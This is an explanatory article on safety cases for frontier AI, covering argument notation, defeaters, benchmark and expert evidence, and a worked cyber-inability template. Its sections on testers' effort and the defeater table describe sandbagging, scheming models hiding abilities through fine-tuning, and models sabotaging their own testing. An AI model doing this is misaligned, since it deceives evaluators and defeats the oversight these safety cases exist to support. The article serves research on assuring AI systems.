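# Safety cases for AI systems: how benchmarks and expert judgement serve as quantitative evidence

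## What a safety case is and how evidence supports its claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Since 2024, researchers, governments and companies have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Much of the evidence about these models comes from expert judgement and from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Specialists have not agreed on how to turn either kind of evidence into a number that supports a safety claim, or on whether a safety case should contain such numbers at all.

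*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: objective, argument, evidence and scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's illustrative sketch, a model fails the objective if its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. An objective can also be a comparison, such as that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. The evidence consists of observable facts, and the argument explains why they give good enough reason to think the developer has met the objective. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds: which model, with which safeguards, available to whom and for how long. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and the developer must write a new safety case once improvements to the model reach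 a stated limit.

Unlike a file of test reports, a safety case must argue for an outcome. A developer that followed a design standard or ran the best available tests must also explain why doing so leaves the risk acceptable. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so the burden of proof lies with the developer. Typically, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer (ideally an independent one) examines it, and a board or regulator decides whether to go ahead.

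### From nuclear plants to AI models

Safety cases began in Britain. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), they were formally introduced to the nuclear industry in 1965. At that time, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly meant following rules about product design. Buhl and colleagues recount that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach because it gave developers little reason to think through the safety of the whole system. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes two later refinements. In the 1970s engineers began to require an explicit argument for how the design, checks and tests together ensure safety, and in the 1990s they structured that argument around claims. Safety cases have since spread to aviation, rail, defence, healthcare and self-driving cars.

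Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics have long complained that a weak safety case gives false assurance.

Work on safety cases for AI began in earnest in March 2024, when *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, set out how a developer might argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) started a research programme on safety cases the same year and adopted the Ministry of Defence's definition. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published three sketches of safety cases for future systems that might try to sabotage their own testing, and judged that none fully dealt with the danger. In 2025 Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argued in a paper also titled *Safety Cases* that the method could help companies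 keep the safety commitments they had made to governments. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

Among specialists from the older industries, Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers adopted the name "safety case" but left out much of the practice. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the final tests are one step among many. AI safety cases mostly start from a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. If the criticism is right, and the published templates largely support it, then an AI safety case depends far more on test results and judgements about them than an aviation one does.

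### How the argument fits together

Most authors draw the argument as a tree. A common notation is Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), which the British firm Adelard developed. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that an assessor can find true or false, an argument as a description of the approach to supporting a claim, and an evidence node as a summary of a piece of evidence with a link to the full report. The top-level claim is what the whole safety case has to establish. Leaf claims, at the bottom of the tree, are specific enough for evidence to support them directly.

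A small example comes from Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, who expanded one branch of a published template for arguing that a model cannot raise the risk of cyberattack. They invented the details for illustration. In outline, part of the branch runs like this:

- Claim: the model poses no risk of harm from novel cyberattacks, meaning new kinds of attack that AI makes possible.
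  - Claim: detecting a novel attack and taking the model offline takes at most seven days.
    - Claim: monitoring detects the attack within one day.
    - Claim: the developer revises the safety case within the time allowed.
    - Claim: the developer takes the model offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.
      - Evidence node: the record of a successful test of the emergency protocol.
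      - Side-claim: the test represents real-world conditions.
    - Side-claim: these activities follow one another without delay.
  - Claim: a novel attack does no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days.
    - Claim: no novel attack in the past did more than that in the seven days after its detection.
    - Side-claim: an accepted theory justifies reasoning from past attacks to AI-enabled ones.

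The seven-day claim rests on a decomposition, which breaks a claim into parts that together amount to it. The claim about damage rests on a substitution, which replaces something hard to assess (attacks that have not happened) with something similar that people can look up. Each step also has a side-claim, sometimes called a warrant, which states an assumption the step needs to be valid. CAE also includes concretion, which gives a vague claim a precise meaning, and calculation, which derives one quantity from others.

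Sources disagree about how much argument is needed to connect a claim to its evidence. Adelard allows an author to link them directly when the reasoning is straightforward. The original template, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), linked the claim about novel attacks directly to documents about monitoring and emergency plans, which Feakins and colleagues single out as a basic error. They have a point, because reasoning about unprecedented attacks is not straightforward. Barrett's expansion shows how many assumptions the direct link omitted.

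Goal Structuring Notation, the main alternative to CAE, uses the terms "goal" for a claim, "strategy" for an argument and "solution" for evidence. It adds separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications, and has two kinds of arrow, one for support and one for context. Its diagrams therefore record more than CAE diagrams, and the notation takes longer to learn.

### Where the uncertainty enters

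An author can make the steps in the upper part of the tree deductive, so that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. Write C₁, C₂ and C₃ for the claims about detection, revision and shutdown, W for the side-claim that no time passes between them, and C for the seven-day claim. Provided the three periods add up to no more than seven days,

C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃ ∧ W ⇒ C.

Without W the inference fails, because the other three claims could all be true even with a fortnight's pause between detection and revision. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step of this kind to be deductive before a safety case is finished, so that "doubts have nowhere to hide". Stating W does not remove the doubts about this step, but it lets a reviewer see them and ask for evidence.

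The step from an evidence node to the claim above it is inductive. A successful drill makes it more credible that the company will switch off a profitable model in a real emergency, but does not guarantee it. More careful drafting cannot make this step deductive, because evidence comes from observing the world and observations can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore have reviewers weigh the evidence. If it is weighty enough, reviewers treat the claim as true in the rest of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby set no general threshold for "enough" because, according to Barrett and colleagues, it depends on the system and on what is at stake.

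Some leaf claims, including some about benchmark scores, follow almost automatically from the evidence. Barrett and colleagues give the example that a model did not score above a cybersecurity apprentice's baseline on a particular set of tasks. The test record settles this claim, so they would assign it a probability of 1, but the claim only reports a measurement. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) separates a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful", with a substitution between the two. In the apprentice example, the useful claim would be that the model is poor at finding weaknesses in real software, and the side-claim would be that the tasks and test conditions resemble real work. Wording the leaf claim narrowly makes the evidence look conclusive but moves all the uncertainty into that side-claim,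 whereas wording it broadly leaves the uncertainty in the link to the evidence. In both cases the uncertainty is near the bottom of the tree, and deductive steps higher up cannot remove it.

Weighing evidence has a precise sense here. Evidence that fits a claim is worth little if it would fit the opposite claim just as well. The mathematician I. J. Good, who worked on codebreaking in the Second World War, proposed the measure

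log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ],

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E | ¬C) the probability of seeing it if C is false. Suppose C says that a model lacks a dangerous skill, and E is a score of zero on a very hard test. A model without the skill would score zero 99% of the time, but a model with the skill might still do so 90% of the time. The ratio is 1.1, its logarithm is close to zero, and the result tells a reviewer almost nothing. On an easier test, which a skilled model would fail only 5% of the time, the same score gives a ratio of about 20. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend putting actual numbers into the formula. They think rough grades such as low, medium and high are enough to make people ask the right question.

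### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The idea has a long history in philosophy. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein applied it to safety cases in *Eliminative Induction* because, in their view, assurance practice had no agreed way to explain how much confidence a safety case deserves. They suggested identifying the reasons for doubt and eliminating them. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) describes confidence as an absence of doubt. On this view, it grows as doubts are eliminated.

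There are three types, and the shutdown claim can illustrate them all.

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false. During a real incident last year, say, the developer took four days to withdraw a model.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The log of the drill turns out to have the wrong times in it, so nobody knows how long the shutdown took.
- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence alone and attacks the inference. The drill went exactly as recorded, but the staff knew it was coming and no revenue was at stake, so it reveals little about what executives would do under commercial pressure.

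Barrett and colleagues raise a doubt about their own example that is very similar to the last one. Usage of these terms varies a little. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper counts insufficient evidence as undercutting and has no separate category for undermining.

Under the rules of Bloomfield and colleagues, a claim can be true, false or unsupported. If a defeater stands, or nobody has yet investigated it, the claim it affects becomes unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. Those claims do not become false, because a worthless drill, for example, does not prove that the company would fail to act. Inferring that a conclusion is false because one argument for it has failed is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The developer can then refute the defeater, change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or openly accept it as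 a residual risk and justify why that risk is tolerable.

### Benchmarks and expert opinion among the kinds of evidence

An evidence node can hold almost anything that bears on a claim. Goemans and colleagues sort the possibilities in four ways. Evidence may be qualitative, like a case study, or quantitative. It may be technical, like an evaluation of a model's capabilities, or social, like a record of good organisational practice. It may be theoretical (a mathematical proof), empirical (a measurement) or subjective. And it may come from inside the company, as development logs do, or from outside, as independent reviews do. Benchmark results and expert opinion fall in different places:

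| Distinction | Benchmark result | Expert opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative or quantitative | Quantitative | Either: a written assessment or a probability |
| Technical or social | Technical | Either, depending on the question |
| Theoretical, empirical or subjective | Empirical | Subjective |
| Internal or external | Depends on who ran the test | Depends on whom the expert works for |

In practice, benchmark evidence is hard to separate from expert judgement. Before a low score can count as evidence of safety, someone has to decide which abilities would be dangerous, how much of each is too much, and whether the test tasks are fair stand-ins for the real activity. To judge whether the tasks are fair stand-ins, Goemans and colleagues suggest expert input or baseline experiments, in which people attempt the same tasks. So the score in the evidence node is empirical, but the side-claim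 that gives it meaning may well rest on opinion. AISI also expects safety cases to draw on negative evidence, such as the failure of a red team (people whose job is to break the safety measures), and notes that a failed attack is evidence only if the attackers were capable and had good reason to try hard.

Which evidence a developer needs depends on the kind of argument it is making. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four:

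- In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm given the measures that constrain it, such as monitoring.
- In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause the harm and claims that it will reliably behave as intended.
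- In a deference argument, the developer relies on the verdict of AI advisers that are at least as credible on the matter as human decision-makers.

They expected developers to move through these in order as systems became more powerful. Inability arguments rely most directly on capability benchmarks, and in 2024 they were the best understood. Buhl and colleagues thought inability arguments would work for early safety cases but eventually fail as models crossed the thresholds. A developer making a control argument still has to show that neither the model nor its users can evade the restrictions, and one making a trustworthiness argument has to show that the model's good behaviour in tests will continue after release.

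### Risk and confidence

A safety case can include two different probabilities that are easy to confuse. Risk covers how likely the system is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Confidence is the probability that a claim in the safety case is true. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny all day. Past records show that this forecast was wrong one time in twenty. If that record is a guide to the future, the forecaster can say that sun is likely and add that the forecast deserves 95% confidence. The 95% describes the forecasting method and the reasons behind the forecast.

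The claim may itself include a probability. A developer might claim that the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack through its model is below 1 in 10,000, and be 90% confident of that. The remaining 10% chance that the claim is wrong can add more to the overall risk than the figure in the claim. If the true chance in that case is 1 in 100, the overall yearly chance is up to 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or roughly 1 in 900, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

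A developer can also trade the strength of a claim against confidence in the argument for it. It can claim that the model poses no cyber risk and have modest confidence in the argument, or claim only that the risk stays below some figure and have more confidence. Barrett and colleagues relay Bloomfield and Rushby's advice that anyone who wants to establish a probability about the system should state it in the claims and argue for it there. People assess confidence in the argument separately, from outside it.

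Unlike a weather forecaster, who can check thousands of past forecasts against the actual weather, a developer arguing that a new AI model will not cause a catastrophe has few comparable claims to look back on. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about a more capable model. Any figure for confidence therefore has to be based on something other than a track record. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for AISI by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, lists how to quantify confidence in an argument among the unsolved problems.

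## A worked example: arguing that a model cannot raise the risk of cyberattack

In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI published one of the first detailed templates for a frontier AI safety case. It sets out an inability argument about hacking, in which the developer claims that the model cannot make anyone a more capable attacker. The template describes a hypothetical model and contains no test results. According to AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, developers already make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe, and writing it down makes it easier to see where people disagree and how the argument could fail. The team chose cyberattack because specialists had already studied the routes to harm in some detail. They called the template a proof of concept and wrote it with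 the models of 2024 in mind.

### The upper levels

The top-level objective is that the system as a whole poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues give no figure for "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical limit reliably. The acceptable level of risk also depends on how much good the system does, so someone outside the safety case has to decide it. That decision is a value judgement, so benchmarks and experts cannot settle it.

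The objective then splits by risk domain: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and any others that matter. The split needs a side-claim that the list includes every major domain and that risks acceptable one at a time are still acceptable when added together. The team expects developers to support this with assessments by outside bodies, including governments, and with standard engineering hazard analyses, which list the ways a system can fail. This support is expert judgement, some of it documented. The template does not develop these two levels further, and its detailed argument starts from the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

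That claim splits into one about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks. Conventional attacks use techniques that specialists understand well and can already observe. Novel attacks would use unknown methods that depend on AI abilities which are still speculative. Goemans and colleagues treat the two as opposites, so they offer no evidence that together they cover every attack. However, a technique that investigators have seen but do not yet understand fits neither definition. The classification of such a technique matters because the template uses tests of the model only for conventional attacks and relies on company procedures for novel ones.

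### Novel attacks

Testers cannot write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so this branch relies on what the developer does after release. The template calls for three pieces of evidence, all of them essentially documents:

- evidence of monitoring, both of how people use the model and of what attackers are doing in general, with help from government agencies and from the centres where companies share information about threats;
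- a protocol for revising the safety case when circumstances change;
- an emergency protocol for taking the model offline quickly.

The seven-day shutdown example that Barrett and colleagues worked out is an expansion of this branch.

The documents are meant to support the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks", but they cannot, because good monitoring and a fast shutdown only limit the damage from an attack that has already begun. The branch is also closer to a control argument than an inability argument, since it depends on measures that surround the model.

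Barrett and colleagues found another difficulty when they tried to apply the method. If reviewers doubt the monitoring and the developer wants to accept that doubt as a residual risk, someone has to estimate how likely an undetected attack is and how bad it would be, even though the attack is by definition unknown. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, but they do not work out what such an argument would look like.

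A developer can take a model offline only while it controls every copy. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can keep and share a copy, so Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for such an open-weight model may need more foresight. Withdrawing a closed model may not gain much time, because open-weight models may soon match it. In 2026 AISI compared models on 70 narrow cyber tasks and found that two open-weight models did about as well as closed models released four and five months before them.

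### Choosing the risk models

The claim about conventional attacks is that the model would not uplift attackers "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards". The developer divides this claim into risk models, which in this template are combinations of a threat actor, a type of attack (such as phishing or writing malware) and a target, without probabilities. Goemans and colleagues work through one risk model in full, in which a technical non-expert wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply.

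The example ranks threat actors in seven tiers. A technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has technical skills but knows little or nothing about security. A cybersecurity apprentice, one tier higher, has one to three years of professional experience or is a less skilled hacker for hire. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend on an operation, so the difference between them is skill. In the highest tier, states spend up to $1 billion and several years on an operation. A model provides uplift if it enables a person to operate at the level of a higher tier. The claim in this branch is therefore that a data analyst with the model's help still cannot find weaknesses as well as an apprentice can.

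Under this definition, a model can make attackers more dangerous without providing any uplift. For example, it might help an apprentice attack fifty targets in the time that one used to take, but the attacker would still be classed as an apprentice. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for a framework that includes larger and more frequent attacks, and attacks by AI systems acting on their own. In their checklist for developers, Barrett and colleagues give "uplift" as an example of a word that can have a stricter meaning near the top of the tree than lower down.

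No developer can test every combination of actor, attack and target. Under the template, developers must test at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated abilities. The reasoning is that an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that the tasks people find difficult are also difficult for AI models.

This level depends entirely on expert judgement to show that the list leaves out nothing important. The template suggests supporting that judgement with risk analyses by recognised outside bodies or an external review of the developer's own analysis. Goemans and colleagues relied mainly on advice from AISI and on a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues about protecting AI models from theft. Several of the template's tiers correspond to that report's categories of thief.

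### Tasks that stand in for the skill

Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag tasks, a common type of exercise in security training, in which the model has to find a hidden string of characters, the flag, in a target system. A computer can score each task by checking whether the model found the flag. One set of tasks covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. In the easiest tasks in the first set, the model has to locate a known flaw from a short description. Harder tasks involve flaws that existing software tools can detect, and the hardest involve new and complex flaws that those tools would miss.

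Before a score on these tasks can support the claim about data analysts, the developer has to show that the tasks resemble the real work or reliably predict success at it. The developer also has to show that the threshold matches what an apprentice can do.

Goemans and colleagues consider experiments the ideal support for the threshold. Non-experts and apprentices attempt the tasks using only internet search, and their scores become the baselines. But these volunteers do not have a criminal's motives or constraints, so their scores may be misleading. Alternatively, specialists can estimate how well each kind of attacker would do. The template allows both kinds of evidence for the tasks as well as the threshold. It also suggests checking whether people can predict how a model's results will carry over to untested conditions.

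The baseline depends on who counts as an apprentice. The template AISI helped write sets the range at one to three years of experience, but AISI has since described apprentice-level cyber tasks as needing less than a year. A developer that uses the newer definition gets a lower baseline, which a model will exceed sooner.

### Three ways to run the test

The template describes three evaluation settings.

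- In a fully automated evaluation, the model works through the tasks as an agent, with tools but without help.
- In an automated evaluation with human oversight, a tester can give the agent hints or adjust the software around it, and can vary the amount of help to find the least that it needs to succeed.
- In a human uplift experiment, researchers randomly assign people to attempt the tasks with or without the model, which they use through a chat window.

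Uplift experiments test the claim most directly, but they are expensive and hard to do well. Goemans and colleagues also want automated tests, because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent that is more capable than the same attacker typing questions into a chat window. Experts decide which settings suit a given risk model and must show that these cover the ways an attacker could use the system.

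Two studies from the research institute RAND show how much can depend on that decision. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift experiment that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted security challenges, half of them with access to leading models of 2025. The uplift was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest sequence of challenges, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder sequences, with or without AI.

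In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running newer models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person running it wrote simple prompts that required no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. Because the models and the setting both changed, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from each. Even so, a developer that relied on the chat experiment alone would have been reassured about challenges that agents could solve a few months later.

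The RAND experiment has another weakness as evidence for an inability argument. The model refused requests from half of the participants with AI access, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times. The template's claim has to hold without safeguards, so an experiment on models that sometimes refuse could underestimate what the models can do.

### The result, and whether the testers tried hard enough

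The branch ends in a leaf claim about one set of tasks in one setting. The claim, which Barrett and colleagues quote from the template, is that during testing the system "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline" on the vulnerability tasks in "Automated Evals with Human Oversight". The evidence node beneath it reads "Evaluation result: secondary review of evaluation result". It holds a benchmark score and a reviewer's check that nobody made a serious error in running the test or interpreting it. A developer would need a similar leaf claim for each other setting it had chosen, and for the tasks on exploiting weaknesses.

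A low score could also mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do. The template therefore includes a side-claim that they did not fail, and Goemans and colleagues consider two ways this claim could be false. The first is that the testers did not try hard enough. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker in the risk model, because a state will work harder on a model than a data analyst will. Under the most demanding standard, testers give the model tools such as a web browser, fine-tune it (train it further) on worked solutions, and keep improving their prompts until further work brings little gain. The evidence that they tried hard enough is mostly documentary: a report on the process, transcripts for independent reviewers, audits of the company, and a record of the techniques that do best on public leaderboards.

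The other possibility is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. In 2024 the team thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of it, but they proposed fine-tuning as a safeguard here too. They argued that a model could not keep a skill hidden through that training unless its abilities had suddenly jumped, and that testers could watch for jumps by tracking how performance grows with model size.

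The inability claim no longer holds for the strongest models of 2026 in this domain. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April, solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which are two tiers above apprentice level. By December, two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI's *path to astra* therefore describes safeguards, and reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests designed to get round its restrictions on cyber assistance. When the template came out, AISI warned that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. It also expected arguments based on safeguards to keep using some inability claims, so the lower half of the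 template remains useful for models for which the main claim is false.

### Eight defeaters

Goemans and colleagues attach eight defeaters to the template. For most of them they also suggest a remedy.

| Reason for doubt | Part of the argument | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A novel attack could do its damage before monitoring picks it up, especially if people are running their own copies of an open model | Novel attacks | None given |
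| Developers have strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw a model | Novel attacks | None given |
| Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of risk models may have gaps | Risk models | Work with national security authorities |
| Evaluators under commercial pressure could choose tasks that the model does badly on | Proxy tasks | Outside validation, or a common standard for tasks |
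| Skills can combine in ways that total scores do not capture | Proxy tasks | The same |
| Some people who find ways to improve a model's performance keep them secret | Testers' effort | A more cautious threshold |
| States may have better training data than the testers, and so get more out of the model by fine-tuning it | Testers' effort | A more cautious threshold |
| A scheming model could hide its abilities even through fine-tuning | Sandbagging | Watch for sudden jumps in ability |

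All eight doubts are about matters such as the choice of tasks or the effort that went into testing, not whether the testers added up the score correctly. Several of the remedies also require more expert judgement. For example, a cautious threshold sits below the level where the model would become dangerous, and someone has to decide how far below. If the gap is too small, it gives no protection against a state with excellent data, and if it is too large, it will rule out harmless models.

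Evaluators can choose unsuitable tasks even without commercial pressure. Barrett and colleagues note that confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, could lead an honest team to pick tasks unlikely to reveal a dangerous ability. They advise teams that notice they have picked a particularly difficult task to replace it with an easier one.

Goemans and colleagues do not work out the remedies, and they ask for research on which defeaters matter most. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, a single unanswered defeater leaves the top-level claim unsupported, so a developer could not complete the safety case just by adding its test results to the template.

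### How the score depends on expert judgement

The template describes eleven evidence nodes, one of which contains the model's score. A score below the apprentice baseline supports the claim about cyber risk only if people have correctly judged that the tasks resemble real work, that an apprentice would score at the baseline, and that the chosen settings match what attackers would do. The claim also depends on a judgement further up the tree that finding weaknesses in infrastructure is among the easiest routes to harm. If that judgement is wrong, and the model's main danger is that it writes excellent phishing emails, the claim can be false even if the score is accurate.

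A baseline experiment can replace the judgement about apprentices. The choice of risk models is harder to check, because no experiment can show that a list of possible attacks is complete. Goemans and colleagues say this kind of uncertainty may be the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

The template has no rule for weighing the two kinds of evidence against each other. Experiments and expert input can both support the tasks and the threshold, and Goemans and colleagues say only that the right type of evidence depends on the claim and on how much certainty it needs. For example, experts might expect an apprentice to solve 60% of the tasks, while a small experiment with real apprentices gives 35% and the model solves 45%. The leaf claim is then true by the experts' figure but false by the experiment's. A developer could defend using either figure, because the experiment measured real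 people, but only a few, and they had no reason to try as hard as a criminal would.

Conflicts between evaluation settings are easier to resolve. The results together have to show that the model provides no uplift, so one score above the threshold in any setting defeats the claim.

Goemans and colleagues also point out that all their claims are binary, so a claim counts as completely true whether its support was overwhelming or barely adequate. They suggest that giving each claim a probability, and carrying those probabilities up the tree, might make the safety case more accurate. They don't settle how a developer would estimate the probabilities, or whether several pieces of inadequate evidence can together be adequate.

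## The case for arguing without probabilities

Goemans and colleagues saw possible benefits in using probabilities but left them out of their template. Tying test results to a numerical limit, they write, "would suggest a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach". They concede that a verbal threshold such as "no unacceptable risk" leaves a lot of room for interpretation, but consider it the most honest choice.

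For example, Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses a limit of a one in ten million yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people. Suppose a model solved 45% of its hacking tasks. To compare that score with the limit, a developer would have to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how much more often they will succeed because of it, and how much damage each success does. The answers would mostly be guesses, but the resulting risk estimate would look like a measurement.

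The word "currently" limits this argument to the methods of 2024, and better methods could overturn it. The argument also allows many numbers lower down in the safety case, such as scores and baselines. Goemans and colleagues decline to put a number on the overall risk. The case against putting a number on confidence in the safety case's argument comes mainly from an older review of methods for calculating one.

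### Twelve methods and how they failed

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), from NASA's Langley Research Center, examined twelve methods from fifteen papers. An assurance argument is the argument part of a safety case. In most of the methods, an analyst rates the evidence at the bottom of the argument, and a formula uses those ratings to calculate confidence in the top-level claim. Five methods use Bayesian networks, which link claims through conditional probabilities. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The twelfth uses weighted averages.

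Most of the papers present their method as a way to help decide whether a system is safe enough to put into service. For ten of the twelve, the inventors had done no empirical test and usually offered a worked example with a sensible-looking answer. One of the other two teams ran an experiment with 31 master's students, but used the same data to tune the method and to assess it. The other gave a presentation to 21 safety experts, 13 of whom then agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway give that agreement little weight, since the experts had no data on accuracy either and may have wanted to please the researchers.

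They then tried to make each method fail by reproducing its inventors' own example and pushing some of the inputs to an extreme. They kept the example's weights and rules where they could, which made it hard to object that they had misused the method. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two of the remaining papers contained no example they could reproduce, and the third paper's example did not suit the test.

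One of the nine, a Bayesian network method by Zhao and colleagues, came with an example that argues from "hazards A and B have been eliminated" to "system S is safe". The inference works only if A and B are the only serious hazards, so a great deal should depend on whether the hazard list is complete. Graydon and Holloway changed the confidence in completeness and nothing else:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
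|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (the original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

The three results lie on a straight line. If c is the confidence in completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, the calculated confidence in safety is about

0.864 + 0.036c.

Confidence that the list is complete can therefore change the result by less than four percentage points, and an analyst who is certain that the list has gaps still gets 86%. The same flaw would be serious in the cyber template. The claim that the developer has found every important route to harm is among the hardest to support there, yet doubt about it would barely change the result.

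A Dempster–Shafer method failed differently. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument that covered 21 hazards, all with fairly good evidence, and it gave a belief of 0.801 in the top-level claim. When they replaced the evidence on one hazard with evidence that pointed strongly the other way, belief fell only to 0.765, and the method still rated the argument acceptable. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and belief fell to 0.079. How finely an analyst divides up hazards is largely a matter of taste, so a developer could make a failing safety case pass by dividing them more finely.

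A third method uses a questionnaire to decide how far to trust a hazard log, the running record of a system's hazards. The questions include whether someone independent checked the log and whether there is information on the competence of the staff. Incompetent staff could still get top marks, because the second question covers only whether the information exists, not whether it shows that they are competent.

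Even a sound formula would need sound inputs, and Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for them. Many of the papers recommend expert judgement, but none gives substantial evidence that the experts' figures are good enough. The workload is also a problem, because the method that gave 86% needs nine probabilities and a table of conditional probabilities for every step of reasoning, and a full argument can have thousands of steps.

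Graydon and Holloway conclude that the inventors of these methods must prove that typical analysts would get trustworthy results. Until someone does, they see "no plausible justification" for using the methods to decide which critical systems to deploy. They do not say that probability theory is wrong. Because they looked for failures, their counterexamples show that a method can go badly wrong but not how often it does. They accept that a method that fails at the extremes might work well on ordinary arguments, but say that only controlled experiments or historical studies could show this. Their review also stops in 2016, and Bloomfield and Rushby have since proposed a method that they say avoids the counterexamples.

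Many safety practitioners are sceptical too. When researchers interviewed 19 of them, 13 were negative about quantitative methods for assessing confidence, one was favourable, and five had no opinion or an unclear one. By the standard Graydon and Holloway applied to the 21 experts, these opinions are weak evidence about whether the methods work. But they suggest that a regulator who demanded a confidence figure would be asking for something few practitioners believe in.

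### What the York engineers want instead

Safety engineers at the University of York give the fullest account of what should replace numerical probabilities. They say little about probabilities themselves and focus on the safety work they think AI developers leave out.

For Feakins and colleagues, that work starts with hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. Developers should first try to eliminate each hazard. If they cannot, they should make the harm less likely or less severe and record the remaining risk. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept this residual risk or spend more on reducing it. In Britain the test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so the owner can stop once further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

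Feakins and colleagues sketch how this might work for a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The hazard comes from the training data, which is too vast for a developer to remove every relevant document. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to discourage harmful answers and, because that is imperfect, adds deliberative alignment, another kind of safety training. Human feedback can also make a model more sycophantic, and the risk owner must decide whether to accept that side effect.

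A reviewer of the cyber template, by contrast, would learn almost nothing about how the model came to lack the dangerous skill. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin with development and continue until the developer retires the system. Their worked example covers weapons and models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. They support the claim about each danger with measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards. A hazard log tracks what still needs attention.

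The York researchers' other demand is for context. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case that is "balanced, integrated and grounded". It combines an argument about ethics, including what people give up for safety, with arguments about the wider system in which the AI operates and about the models themselves. One example is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical danger is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The claim that doctors and engineers have dealt with this danger is linked to a technical claim that training penalised the model for such recommendations, and a reviewer needs to be able to trace that link.

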